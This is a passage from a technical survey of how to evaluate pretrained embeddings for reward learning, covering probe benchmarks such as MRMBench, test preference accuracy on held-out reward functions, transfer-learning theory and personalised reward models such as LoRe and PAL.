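To test whether MRMBench scores predict the results of reinforcement learning, the MRMBench study trained ten reward models, using two Llama models and five amounts of preference data between 50,000 and 400,000 pairs. It then used each reward model to train the same chatbot by reinforcement learning and measured how often the chatbot's answers beat those it gave before that training. The average score on the hard version of MRMBench had a correlation of 0.89 with this win rate. For each quality, the score's correlation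 with a win rate for that quality alone was above 0.8. RM-Bench and RewardBench, which measure how often a reward model ranks fixed pairs correctly, had lower correlations of 0.78 and 0.34.

This is good evidence for probing, with two reservations. First, the ten reward models differ only in their base model and the amount of training data. More data could improve the probe scores and the chatbots separately, which would make them correlate even if neither depended on the other. Second, the two competing benchmarks test finished reward models, not new ones trained on the embedding, so the experiment doesn't show that probes are a better measure than preference accuracy on a test set.

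MRMBench also shows how reward training changes an embedding. The table gives accuracies on the easy version for two ordinary language models as baselines and four reward models of similar sizes. The Llama baseline is the Instruct version, which Meta had already trained on instructions and preferences.

| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
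| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (baseline) | 80.4 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 89.1 | 79.1 |
| GPM-Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B (baseline) | 68.7 | 60.1 | 58.8 | 64.9 | 88.4 | 74.2 |
| GPM-Gemma-2B | 74.0 | 63.8 | 66.1 | 70.5 | 90.9 | 82.1 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
| A reward model based on OpenLLaMA 3B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.7 | 91.1 | 82.2 |

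The two GPM models beat their baselines on all six qualities, and Huo and colleagues conclude that reward training puts human preferences into the embedding. RM-Gemma-2B beats its baseline on five qualities but falls 14 points below it on harmlessness. A Mistral reward model also scores below its baseline on harmlessness, at 62.8% compared with 68.6%. A single average would hide these losses. RM-Gemma-2B, for example, averages 74.4%, five points above its baseline.

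But the last two rows match to within a fifth of a point on all six qualities, which seems unlikely for two different networks. Probably both probes have learned almost nothing and give the most common answer to nearly every item. If so, a constant answer scores about 74.4% on average, which is higher than Gemma 2 2B's score and less than one point below Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's. Complexity is the clearest case, with 12,016 of its 13,875 training responses in one class. A gain of two or three points over the baseline there may just mean that the probe no longer distinguishes between the classes.

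Harmlessness has nearly balanced classes, so its figures are easier to trust. Llama's rise from 80.4% to 90.9% is probably a real improvement, and RM-Gemma-2B's 54.5% suggests that its embedding has lost most of the information about harm that a linear probe could detect. For the other five qualities, a score that corrects for unequal classes, as F1 partly does, would be better.

### Preferences before preference training

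Gemma 2 2B has only been pretrained, yet a probe on it predicts harmlessness with 68.7% accuracy. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (August 2026) tested whether probes can also predict preferences before a model has had preference training. It trained linear probes to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, using the activations of three small language models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 0.6B) before and after preference training. The accuracies below are for pairs of responses, so guessing gives 50%.

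| Dataset | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 57.7–61.5% | 57.7–61.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 60.2–62.6% | 60.0–62.8% |
| Nectar | 75.3–79.0% | 76.3–80.4% |

The results depended heavily on the choice of dataset and hardly at all on preference training. Human annotators agree on only about 63% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, which may partly explain the low figures for that dataset. Fitting probes on 500 labelled pairs took less than a minute.

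The models might have seen these datasets, labels included, during pretraining. To rule this out, the study repeated the test with Llama 2, which came out four months before Nectar, and the probe still reached 78.3%. Some of the probe's high accuracy on Nectar may also come from a preference for longer or shorter answers, because its errors there correlated with the difference in length between the two responses.

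Probes can also find information that a model's answers don't reveal. When prompted to pick the better response, Qwen 3 0.6B did no better than chance on all three datasets, though a probe on its activations reached 75% accuracy on Nectar. With larger models, prompting works better than probing. Gemma 3 4B picked the preferred Nectar response 85% of the time when prompted, compared with 78% for the probe, so a linear probe can miss much of what a network can use.

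Preference training may remove information about some people's preferences. On PRISM, a dataset from a wide range of populations, the preferred and rejected responses had clearly different average activations in a pretrained Llama model. The difference was much smaller in the standard version, which had gone through instruction and preference training. This resembles RM-Gemma-2B's loss of information about harmlessness, although the evidence here is a smaller distance between averages rather than a drop in probe accuracy.

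### The need for known features

The obvious objection to feature probes is that somebody has to know the features and label them. Bobu and colleagues note that people can't always put into words what they care about. An engineer listing features for a robot that finds lost items would probably not think of barking.

Probing requires feature labels, but new users don't have to provide them. Researchers collect the labels once and reuse them for every embedding they want to compare. In a simulator, the program can compute features such as the distance to the laptop, so nobody has to label them. For text, another AI model can supply the labels. Huo and colleagues extended MRMBench by having GPT-4o label 13,200 responses for fairness and 11,000 for ethics. The probe scores again correlated with the trained chatbots' win rates, at 0.88 and 0.83. However, such a probe measures fairness as GPT-4o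 labels it, which may differ from how a particular user would judge it.

The objection that the features must be known in advance is harder to answer. Bobu and colleagues argue that people share features much more than they share rewards, so a short list can serve many people. That is reasonable for tasks involving mugs on tables, but less so for chatbots, where Huo and colleagues concede that harmlessness alone might need to be divided by culture and religion. An embedding could have an FPE of zero on every listed feature and still contain no information about an unlisted one.

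Zhang and colleagues' reward probe requires recorded rewards but no list of known features. It can't rank embeddings when the rewards are so easy to predict that even an untrained network's features suffice, and it needs enough rewarded states to learn from. It also tests an embedding against a single reward function, so it closely resembles testing on held-out reward functions.

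## The case for testing on reward functions held out from pretraining

Researchers pretrain an embedding so that they can learn new reward functions from little data. The most direct test is therefore to learn some new ones and count the mistakes. Suppose fifty owners of the coffee robot, none of whom contributed to the pretraining, give twenty labels each, and the resulting reward models correctly predict 85% of the owners' further choices. The embedding then works for people like these, even if no one can list what they care about.

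Testing on held-out reward functions removes the main obstacle to probing, the need to know the features in advance. If some owners want the mug's handle to point towards them, the test will expose an embedding that lacks this feature, because a reward model that can't tell where the handle points will mispredict some of their choices. The test also accounts for how hard it is to find the right head from twenty labels, whereas researchers fit a probe on thousands of behaviours.

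In a simulation, where the true reward function is known, one could also compare its weights with the learned ones. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue against this because many different weights produce the same ranking of behaviours. If the robot rarely comes near a person, a large error in the weight for distance from people changes almost no choices. They prefer to compare the choices themselves, on examples from the setting where the robot will work. A reward model trained on simulated movements but meant for a real arm should be tested on real movements. Ellis and colleagues also see a drawback in judging a reward model by the behaviour it produces, since a robot with the right learned reward can still behave badly if its own training failed.

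### The test, step by step

1. Choose a family of reward functions and draw several that played no part in pretraining. In a simulation, this usually means drawing random weights for known features. With real users, each person counts as one reward function.
2. Split the behaviours into a training set and a test set, and form pairs within each.
3. Label the pairs according to each reward function.
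4. For each reward function and each label budget, train a new head on the embedding.
5. Count how many test pairs each new reward model ranks correctly.
6. Repeat with other random seeds, then average over seeds and reward functions.
7. Run the same test, with the same reward functions and pairs, on every embedding in the comparison.

Bobu and colleagues, who used 20 held-out reward functions in their robot simulations, call the result *test preference accuracy* (TPA). For J held-out reward functions and a budget of m labels each,

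TPA(m) = (1/J) Σ_j a_j(m),

where a_j(m) is the share of test pairs that the reward model for function j ranks correctly after training on m labels. Guessing gives 50%.

In step 2, researchers have to split the trajectories before pairing them. If they form the pairs first, the same trajectory can appear in both the training and test sets, and the reward model may rank it correctly in the test because it was trained on other comparisons involving that trajectory. Noise in the test labels also lowers the score that a perfect reward model would get. When two behaviours differ in reward by 1, a simulated person who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the better one only 73% of the time, so even the true reward function would score 73% on such pairs, compared with 100% without noise.

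Simulating the test removes part of its advantage over probing, because researchers have to build the reward functions from features they already know. Only labels from real people can reveal preferences the researchers hadn't thought of.

### Label budgets and baselines

Comparing embeddings by their accuracy at a single number of labels can mislead. Suppose one embedding contains only the distance to the laptop and another contains all four features that owners care about. A head on the first has one weight to learn, so it nears its best accuracy after a handful of labels. A head on the second has four weights to learn and may do worse at first, but it keeps improving after the first has stopped. The first embedding could therefore score higher in a test with five labels, while the second could score higher in a test with a hundred.

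*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) plots loss against the number of labels. Measuring accuracy at a fixed number of labels takes a vertical slice through this curve. A horizontal slice gives the number of labels needed to reduce the loss to some level ε, which the paper calls ε sample complexity. The horizontal slice is often more useful for a household robot, because the owner's patience limits how many labels the robot can get. If the curves for two embeddings cross, either kind of slice can favour either embedding, depending on where it is taken, so researchers should publish the whole curve.

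The comparison also needs an embedding from an untrained network with random weights. Such a network still gives different behaviours different embeddings, and a head can learn something from them, so scoring above 50% doesn't show that pretraining helped. For example, a pretrained embedding that reaches 70% shows no benefit if an untrained network of the same size reaches 72%. Bobu and colleagues point out that a random embedding also can't have picked up spurious correlations from pretraining data. In their simulations it often beat embeddings pretrained on preferences. As an upper reference point, a head trained directly on the true features shows how well the same labels would work with a perfect embedding.

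### Calibrated features

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, used held-out reward functions to study preferences that change with context. Someone who wants a robot arm to keep away from the stove may not mind where it goes while the stove is cold. Their method learns *calibrated features*, which are small networks that each take a known feature, such as the distance to the stove, together with the full state of the scene, and return an adjusted value. When the stove is off, the network should return nearly the same value for every distance. To train each network, a user compares two states and says in which one the robot better respects that feature, or that there is no difference.

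They built three simulated settings, in which a state consists of 23 numbers:

- In Weighted Block, the arm carries a block. The features are its height above the table and its distances from the stove and the laptop, and the context is the block's weight and the stove's heat.
- In Cup, the features are the cup's angle and the distances from the stove and the laptop. The context is how full the cup is and how hot the stove is.
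- In Utensil, the features are whether the utensil points at a person and the distances from the person and the stove. The context is the utensil's sharpness and the stove's heat.

Each true reward function was a weighted sum of the three calibrated features, with weights of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Ten of the 125 possible combinations served as held-out reward functions. The simulated user followed the Bradley–Terry model with all rewards multiplied by 20, so a reward gap of 0.1 gave the better state an 88% chance of being preferred. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues split 10,000 states into 80% for training and 20% for testing, six times with different seeds. Each test used up to 1,000 pairs of unseen states and left out near-ties.

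The baselines learned an embedding of seven numbers from ordinary preferences by training a shared network with heads for 1, 10, 25 or 50 reward functions. All methods received the same number of pretraining labels, 100 when the context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three. The table gives the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly after five and ten labels per new reward function. The baseline figures come from whichever baseline did best.

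| Setting | Features affected by context | Calibrated, 5 labels | Best baseline, 5 labels | Calibrated, 10 labels | Best baseline, 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Block | All three | 80.8 | 74.2 | 84.8 | 77.3 |
| | Stove distance | 80.2 | 65.3 | 84.1 | 69.8 |
| | Table distance | 80.4 | 66.3 | 84.4 | 69.7 |
| | Laptop distance | 79.4 | 66.5 | 82.8 | 70.5 |
| Cup | All three | 80.7 | 71.4 | 82.4 | 72.6 |
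| | Stove distance | 74.7 | 65.3 | 81.3 | 69.2 |
| | Cup angle | 76.3 | 66.0 | 83.5 | 68.8 |
| | Laptop distance | 81.4 | 69.0 | 84.0 | 73.1 |
| Utensil | All three | 79.3 | 75.4 | 82.3 | 77.5 |
| | Stove distance | 85.5 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 78.3 |
| | Human distance | 82.7 | 69.1 | 85.3 | 76.2 |
| | Pointing at human | 80.2 | 74.3 | 82.5 | 77.2 |

The gains range from 4 to 15 percentage points. They average 11 or 12 points when the context affects one feature and about 7 when it affects all three. In every row, calibrated features with five labels beat the best baseline with ten. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method needs a tenth as many labels to reach the same accuracy.

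Much of this advantage probably comes from information the method is given in advance. It starts with formulas for the three base features. When the context affects only one of them, that feature is also specified in advance. The method then keeps the true values of the other two and uses all 100 pretraining labels for the one that changes. The results show that this information is valuable, but they provide less evidence about how to learn an embedding without it.

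The experiment also shows how hard it is to hold reward functions out completely. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues chose the heads' architecture and training settings partly by accuracy on ten test reward functions in Weighted Block. A stricter protocol would have used a third set of reward functions for those choices. Halving all the weights also doesn't change a ranking, so the 125 combinations produce only 98 different rankings, and a held-out function could rank every state exactly as a training function does. That overlap could have helped only the baselines, because calibrated features are never trained on reward functions.

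A bigger omission is the reward accuracy of a random embedding. The experiment includes an untrained network only when measuring feature error, so we can't tell whether pretraining improved the baselines' reward accuracy at all.

Calibrated features worked best frozen, especially with few labels, when the head had only three weights to learn. Freezing the baselines made little difference at five or ten labels, but with more labels the fine-tuned versions did better. The main results therefore compare frozen calibrated features under a linear head with fine-tuned baselines under a head with a hidden layer. This is a fair way to compare methods, because each gets its best configuration, but comparing the embeddings alone would require freezing them all and using the same head.

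Twelve people then taught the robot their own views on two of the features, the utensil's distance from a person and from the stove. They rated how well the results matched their preferences on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rose from 12.3 for the unadjusted features to 19.4 after 25 answers and 22.3 after 50, but only to 22.7 after 100. Five of the twelve had individual ideas about the stove, and one participant wanted the arm to stay away from it even when it was off. The ten held-out reward functions couldn't represent these differences because they varied the weights of the features but shared one assumption about what a cold stove means.

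### An embedding with one feature out of four

A small calculation shows how much the choice of reward functions can change the score. Suppose people care about four features, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. An embedding keeps the first perfectly and loses the other three. Each owner's reward is a weighted sum of all four, r = w · f.

For a pair of behaviours that differ by d in their features, the true reward gap is w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄. The best possible head knows w₁ but can see only d₁, so it predicts a gap of w₁d₁. It ranks the pair correctly if the two gaps have the same sign. Their correlation is

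ρ = |w₁| / ‖w‖,

and ρ² is the first feature's share of the variance in the owner's reward.

The probability of equal signs follows from a picture. Two normal variables with correlation ρ behave like the positions of a random point in the plane, measured along two lines that meet at an angle θ with cos θ = ρ. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The signs differ only if it falls in one of two wedges of angle θ, which happens with probability 2θ/2π = θ/π. The accuracy is therefore

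1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

| First feature's share of reward variance | Best possible accuracy | FPE per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.75 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.75 |

A linear probe predicts the first feature without error and can do no better than predict the average for each of the other three, so the squared errors are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The FPE is therefore 3, or 0.75 per feature, for every owner. The embedding's accuracy, however, ranges from perfect to useless depending on the owner. An evaluator can truthfully report 90% by drawing owners who care mostly about the first feature, or 50% by drawing owners who are indifferent to it.

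Even when reward functions are drawn without bias, the result depends heavily on which ones are drawn. If all directions of the weight vector are equally likely, accuracy averages about 65% across reward functions, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The average over ten of them therefore has a standard error of about 3 points. Adding test pairs doesn't help much, because 1,000 pairs already measure the accuracy for one reward function to within about 1.5 points. Using the same ten functions for every embedding removes only part of the variation. Two embeddings that each keep a different one of the four features are equally good on average, but their scores on ten random reward functions would typically differ by about four points.

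This problem affects many published error bars. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues average over the ten reward functions, then report the spread over six seeds. Their error bars reflect how much the result would change with different states and labels, but not how much it would change with ten different reward functions.

### What pretraining has to cover

The choice of reward functions also matters in pretraining if the embedding learns from preferences. Suppose all the pretraining reward functions depend only on the first of the four features. An embedding that keeps only this feature fits them perfectly, so nothing in training forces the network to keep the rest. With that embedding, predictions for a later owner who cares only about the second feature will be no better than chance, however many labels the owner gives.

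Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, turned this observation into a condition called *task diversity*. A task here means learning one reward function. For any candidate embedding, they define two quantities:

- d_avg is the extra loss from using the candidate in place of the true embedding, with the best head for each task, averaged over the pretraining tasks.
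- d_worst is the largest such extra loss on any new task that might come up.

The pretraining tasks are diverse if, for every candidate embedding,

d_worst ≤ d_avg/ν + ε,

with ν well above zero and ε small. An embedding that does well in pretraining must then do reasonably well on every new task. When all pretraining tasks use only the first feature, the one-feature embedding has a d_avg of zero and a positive d_worst. With ε = 0, no value of ν can satisfy the condition.

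For linear heads trained by logistic regression, ν is, up to a constant factor, the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA/t, where the rows of A are the weight vectors of the t tasks. This eigenvalue measures how much weight the tasks give to the direction they use least. With four features and weight vectors of length 1, the eigenvalues add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 0.25, which it reaches when the tasks cover all directions equally. If the least-used direction gets only 1% of the total, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.01.

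Let d be the number of values in the raw input, k the number in the embedding, n the number of labels per pretraining task and m the number for the new task. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that the extra loss on the new task is at most

(1/ν) · (√(dk²/(nt)) + √(k/n)) + √(k/m).

The bracketed part is the error from an imperfect embedding, and it shrinks as pretraining data grow. Poor coverage multiplies this error, so a fall in ν from 0.25 to 0.01 makes it 25 times as large. The last term is the error from fitting the new head. For the coffee robot, with d = 2,037, k = 4 and m = 20, it is 0.45, compared with √(d/m) ≈ 10 for learning from the raw input. As with the earlier bound for linear heads, these numbers are useful for comparison but are not predictions of actual error.

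In *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result for squared loss. If the pretraining tasks cover all k directions about equally, the number of labels a new task needs is proportional to k instead of d. They also require the inputs to vary during pretraining in every direction in which they will vary later. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot did not meet this condition because its spoon nearly always came from the front.

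Both theorems assume that one embedding suits all tasks exactly and that each pretraining task has more labels than the raw input has dimensions, which for the coffee robot would mean thousands of labels per task. The multi-reward baselines of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues had between 2 and 30, so the theorems don't determine how many reward functions to spread a small number of labels over. Using 10 or 25 reward functions usually worked better than using 50, probably because 50 left too few labels for each. An embedding pretrained on a single reward function was also competitive, although its ν is zero. This is consistent with the theory, which gives only an upper limit on the error. A network trained for one reward function can keep other information through its random starting weights, and fine-tuning can recover some more.

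People's reward functions probably don't share one small set of features exactly. Datta, Hengartner and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization*, allow for this. In their linear model, each task's weight vector has a part that lies in k shared directions, with a variance of 1 in each, and an individual part with a smaller variance φ in each of the other p − k. The shared part then accounts for

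k / (k + φ(p − k))

of the total variance. Small individual differences add up quickly. With 3 shared directions out of 23 and φ = 0.1, the share is 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. If a frozen embedding kept only the shared directions, the arcsine formula would limit a reward function with this share to about 78% accuracy. In proofs and simulations, Datta and colleagues found that predictions on new tasks depend on this share and on how precisely pretraining recovers the shared directions.

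Datta and colleagues call φ "task diversity", which is confusing because the diversity Tripuraneni and colleagues describe helps, while φ hurts. The network learns what to keep from variety within the shared directions, but variety outside them is particular to each task and can't transfer. Datta and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which repeated or very similar tasks were still useful for pretraining, so adding more varied reward functions doesn't always help.

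The theory also suggests a harder test, which is to hold out a whole direction, for example by pretraining only on reward functions that ignore the stove and testing on ones that don't. This tests whether an embedding works for a new kind of preference, whereas held-out functions drawn in the same way as the pretraining ones can only show that it works for similar functions. Changing the dataset as well makes the test harder still. A high TPA means something different in each case, so a published TPA should come with a description of how the reward functions were chosen.

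### What an average hides

Suppose 90% of owners care only about the first feature and 10% care only about the second. The embedding that keeps only the first feature can reach 100% accuracy for the first group and 50% for the second. Most people would consider its 95% average excellent, even though the robot does no better than chance for a tenth of the owners.

This matters in practice for systems that serve many people. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrain one encoder on movements from all users, freeze it, and fit a separate reward model for each group of users with similar preferences, partly because a single policy for everyone often neglects minority preferences. But if the shared encoder has lost the feature that a minority cares about, a separate reward model for that group can't recover it.

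Results can differ a lot between people even in a small study. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) asked 15 licensed drivers to compare simulated manoeuvres. They predicted each driver's choices first from four hand-coded features, then with an additional feature that a neural network learned from that driver's own answers. On 75 test comparisons per driver, the learned feature improved accuracy by between 2% and 21% for 14 drivers. It made no difference for the other driver, whose choices the hand-coded features had already predicted more accurately than anyone else's. The smallest gains amount to one or two comparisons and could be due to chance. An average gain would have hidden that the learned feature greatly improved predictions for some drivers and barely improved them for others.

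The theory has a similar gap between the typical case and the worst case. The main bound of Du and colleagues holds for the average over new tasks, provided the tasks don't strongly favour any direction. For any one fixed task, their bound can be up to k times as large, where k is the number of features. That is a factor of four with four features, but with hundreds, a good average would be little assurance to someone with an unusual preference.

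For these reasons, researchers should report the worst result along with the average. If the family includes every possible reward function, any embedding that has lost information will score 50% on the worst one, so the worst result no longer separates good embeddings from bad ones. The family should therefore contain only preferences that somebody could plausibly have. The lowest score also tends to fall as researchers draw more functions, which makes a test with 50 functions look harsher than a test with ten. Reporting a low percentile avoids this. For the one-feature embedding and random weights, the average score is 65%, but the score is below 53% on a tenth of the reward functions.

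Measurement noise also makes the lowest score lower. When the true accuracy is 80%, twenty test comparisons give a standard error of about 9 points, so the lowest of ten people's scores will often look bad by chance. Averaging each person's score over several seeds reduces noise from training, but only more test comparisons from that person can reduce the noise from a small test set.

When the features are known, publishing the accuracy for each reward function also provides some of the diagnostic information that a probe would. If all the low scores are for reward functions with a large weight on the distance from the stove, the embedding has probably lost that distance, or has stored it in a form that a small head can't use with so few labels.

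## Individual users as held-out reward functions in language models

Every chatbot user has a reward function, so users are a natural source of held-out reward functions for language models. If a dataset records who chose each response, researchers can leave some users out of training and run the held-out test on them. However, researchers can't control how much users disagree. If nearly everyone prefers the same responses, an embedding can score well without containing any information about individual taste.

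### A few weights for each person

Most methods borrow an idea from recommender systems. Imagine a table with one row per user and one column per response, where each cell holds the reward that the user gives the response. If everyone judges responses by the same B qualities and differs only in how much each quality matters to them, the whole table follows from B weights per user and B feature values per response. Nobody could list a column for every possible text, so a network computes the features φ, and the reward of user u for response y to prompt x becomes

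r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y).

This is a linear head on a short list of shared features. Researchers often compute that list from a large frozen embedding e, using a matrix A with B rows:

r_u = w_u · (A e) = (Aᵀw_u) · e.

Each user then has a linear head on the large embedding, but all the heads lie in one shared subspace with B dimensions. Learning takes two stages:

1. Training: take labels from many identified users and find the features φ and the weights of every user that together minimise the cross-entropy loss.
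2. Adaptation: freeze φ and fit only the weights of a new user, which is ordinary logistic regression.

Since the new user's weights are fitted from scratch, their held-out choices test whether φ is useful beyond the people whose data trained it. The labels determine the subspace the features span but not the individual features. For any invertible matrix M, the features Mφ with weights (Mᵀ)⁻¹w_u give the same rewards, so without further constraints one can't interpret a single feature as, say, humour.

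The number of labels a new user must give depends largely on the number of weights. In the earlier bound for linear heads, the error shrinks as √(k/n) for k weights and n labels. Bringing √(k/n) down to 0.5 takes four labels per weight, which means 20 labels for 5 weights, 128 for 32, and 16,384 for the 4,096 weights of a full head. But with fewer shared features, a user's taste is more likely to lie outside the subspace.

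### The reward-feature model

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) calls this architecture the reward-feature model and motivates it with a guessing game. For one pair of responses, let p_h be the probability that user h prefers the first. A general model has to make the same guess for everyone, so it correctly predicts at most a share max(E p_h, 1 − E p_h) of the choices, where E is the average over users. A model that can tailor its guess to each user can reach E max(p_h, 1 − p_h), which is never lower.

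Personalisation can gain at most the difference between the best accuracy a personal model can reach and the best a general model can reach. That difference depends on why people disagree. Suppose 60% of all answers favour the first response. If 60% of people always choose it and 40% never do, a personal model can reach 100%. If everyone chooses it 60% of the time, a personal model can reach only 60%, the same as a general one. Data with one answer per person can't distinguish these two cases.

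Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound that treats labels and raters separately. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from the population, give n labels each. Let L_S be a model's average loss on these labels and L its expected loss across the whole population, including people who were never raters. With the loss rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

|L − L_S| ≤ (1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

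V_within is the variance of the loss across a single rater's labels, averaged over raters. V_between is the variance of the expected loss across raters. The proof first averages each rater's n losses. These averages are independent, although labels from the same rater are not, and each has variance V_within/n + V_between. The proof is completed by applying Bernstein's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities.

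More labels per rater shrink only the first variance. To see how much this matters, take V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, values chosen only for illustration:

| Raters | Labels per rater | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

With a hundred raters, ten thousand labels are nearly as good as infinitely many, but spreading those ten thousand over more raters is far better. Collecting only one label per rater can't be right for training this model, even though a literal reading of the bound implies that it's best. A rater's own weights can fit a single label whatever the features are, so training on it would barely improve the features.

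The bound avoids this problem only because it applies to a single model fixed in advance. For a model chosen by training, Barreto and colleagues replace g with ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of models needed to approximate every candidate. Their general estimate of ln N grows with the number of users times the number of possible prompts times the square of the number of possible responses. The result shows why raters matter but does not give a usable figure for a language model.

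The main experiments used simulated users. Each user likes or dislikes each of 13 measurable properties of a response, which gives 8,192 possible users. The properties include the response's length, its number of adverbs and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. The simulated users labelled 60,829 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses, and the language model Gemma 1.1 2B learned shared features from their choices without access to the 13 properties. The features were then tested on another 500 simulated users held out from training.

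With ten labels per new user and 32 features, the model predicted about 70% of choices. Thirty labels were enough to adapt well, and further labels helped only slightly. Accuracy rose with the number of training raters, as expected from the bound. When tastes became more varied, a general reward model got worse, while the personal model barely changed if it had at least 32 features. The rule of four labels per weight is only a rough guide, since the model reached about 70% with ten labels for 32 weights.

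Barreto and colleagues also adapted the last layer of the general model to each new user with the same ten labels. This did no better than leaving it unchanged, and they conclude that features learned without distinguishing between raters miss what the raters disagree about. Another possible reason is that the last layer of this Gemma model has 2,048 inputs, so adapting it meant fitting 64 times as many weights from the same ten labels.

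A second experiment came closer to real people by using existing reward models as users, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for another dataset, PersonalLLM. Each model took a turn as the new user and provided 50 labels. Because these models agree so often, the experiment excluded examples where two or fewer of them disagreed with the majority. On the remaining examples, the reward-feature model matched or beat the general model in most cases. This is evidence that shared features can capture disagreement, but it doesn't show how much disagreement an ordinary set of conversations contains.

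### LoRe

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use the same two stages on a frozen embedding of 4,096 numbers from Skywork, an existing reward model. A learned matrix turns the embedding into B basic rewards. Each user's weights are positive and add up to 1, so a personal reward is a weighted average of the basic ones. The general baseline is one linear head on the same embedding, trained on everyone's labels together. They compared the two on three datasets:

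- PersonalLLM has 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, all scored by ten reward models. Each simulated user is a random weighting of those ten scores. There were 1,000 seen users with 45 labels each and 1,000 unseen users with 9.
- Reddit TL;DR contains choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Bose and colleagues used 20 seen and 20 unseen annotators, with 50 labels for each unseen one.
- PRISM contains conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries. There were 643 seen and 643 unseen users, with about four labels each.

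The table gives the published percentages of choices predicted correctly.

| Dataset | General head, seen users | General head, unseen users | LoRe, seen users | LoRe, unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 86.3 | 86.4 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | 87.8 | 87.2 | 94.6 | 93.6 |
| PersonalLLM, near uniform | 93.2 | 93.1 | 96.0 | 96.1 |
| TL;DR, 100 labels per seen user | 60.0 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 66.2 |
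| TL;DR, 150 labels per seen user | 63.2 | 64.3 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | 64.0 | 61.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 |

On these figures, LoRe predicts new users' preferences about as well as those of the users it was trained on. On PRISM, it gains ten points from only four labels per person.

That result has not held up. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found a bug in the released code. The code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected one as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks, so a linear head could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. When they gave both responses the same format, LoRe's accuracy on unseen pairs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. Citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, they say the bug explains the higher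 published accuracies. The published PRISM figure is 71%, not 98%, so the bug's exact effect on the table is unclear.

Two other groups have rerun LoRe. On PRISM, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports 59.7% for LoRe on unseen users and 60.2% for a general model. On PersonalLLM, the two groups got different results. Xu and colleagues, using a frozen Skywork embedding, found LoRe five points ahead of the general head, while Lee and colleagues, who fine-tuned a small language model throughout, found it about two points behind.

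### Other ways to share features

PAL, introduced by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, gives each user an ideal point a_u, an imaginary perfect response. In one version, the reward is higher the closer a response lies to this point in a learned space:

r_u = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖² = −‖f(x, y)‖² + 2 f(x, y) · f(a_u) − ‖f(a_u)‖².

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels when two responses are compared. The first term doesn't depend on the user. Only the middle term makes the comparison personal, and it is linear in f(x, y), so PAL amounts to a general reward plus a personal linear head. Each user's ideal point is a weighted average of K shared prototypes, so a new user requires learning only K weights.

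For the case where f is linear, Chen and colleagues prove that the extra loss for a new user is at most of order

√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m),

where D is the size of the embedding, N the number of training users and m the number of labels per user. The second term is the familiar cost of fitting K weights. The first is the cost of learning the shared part. With D = 4,096 it falls below 1 only when there are more than 16 million training users, so the proof confirms the reasoning but not the performance of any real system.

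PAL's best-known result is 91.6% accuracy in predicting the preferences of unseen TL;DR users from ten labels each, compared with 55.4% for a general model. But these preferences were synthetic. A rule relabelled the data by length, so that the majority always preferred the longer summary and the minority the shorter one. PAL therefore needed a new user's labels for little more than identifying which of the two groups the user belonged to.

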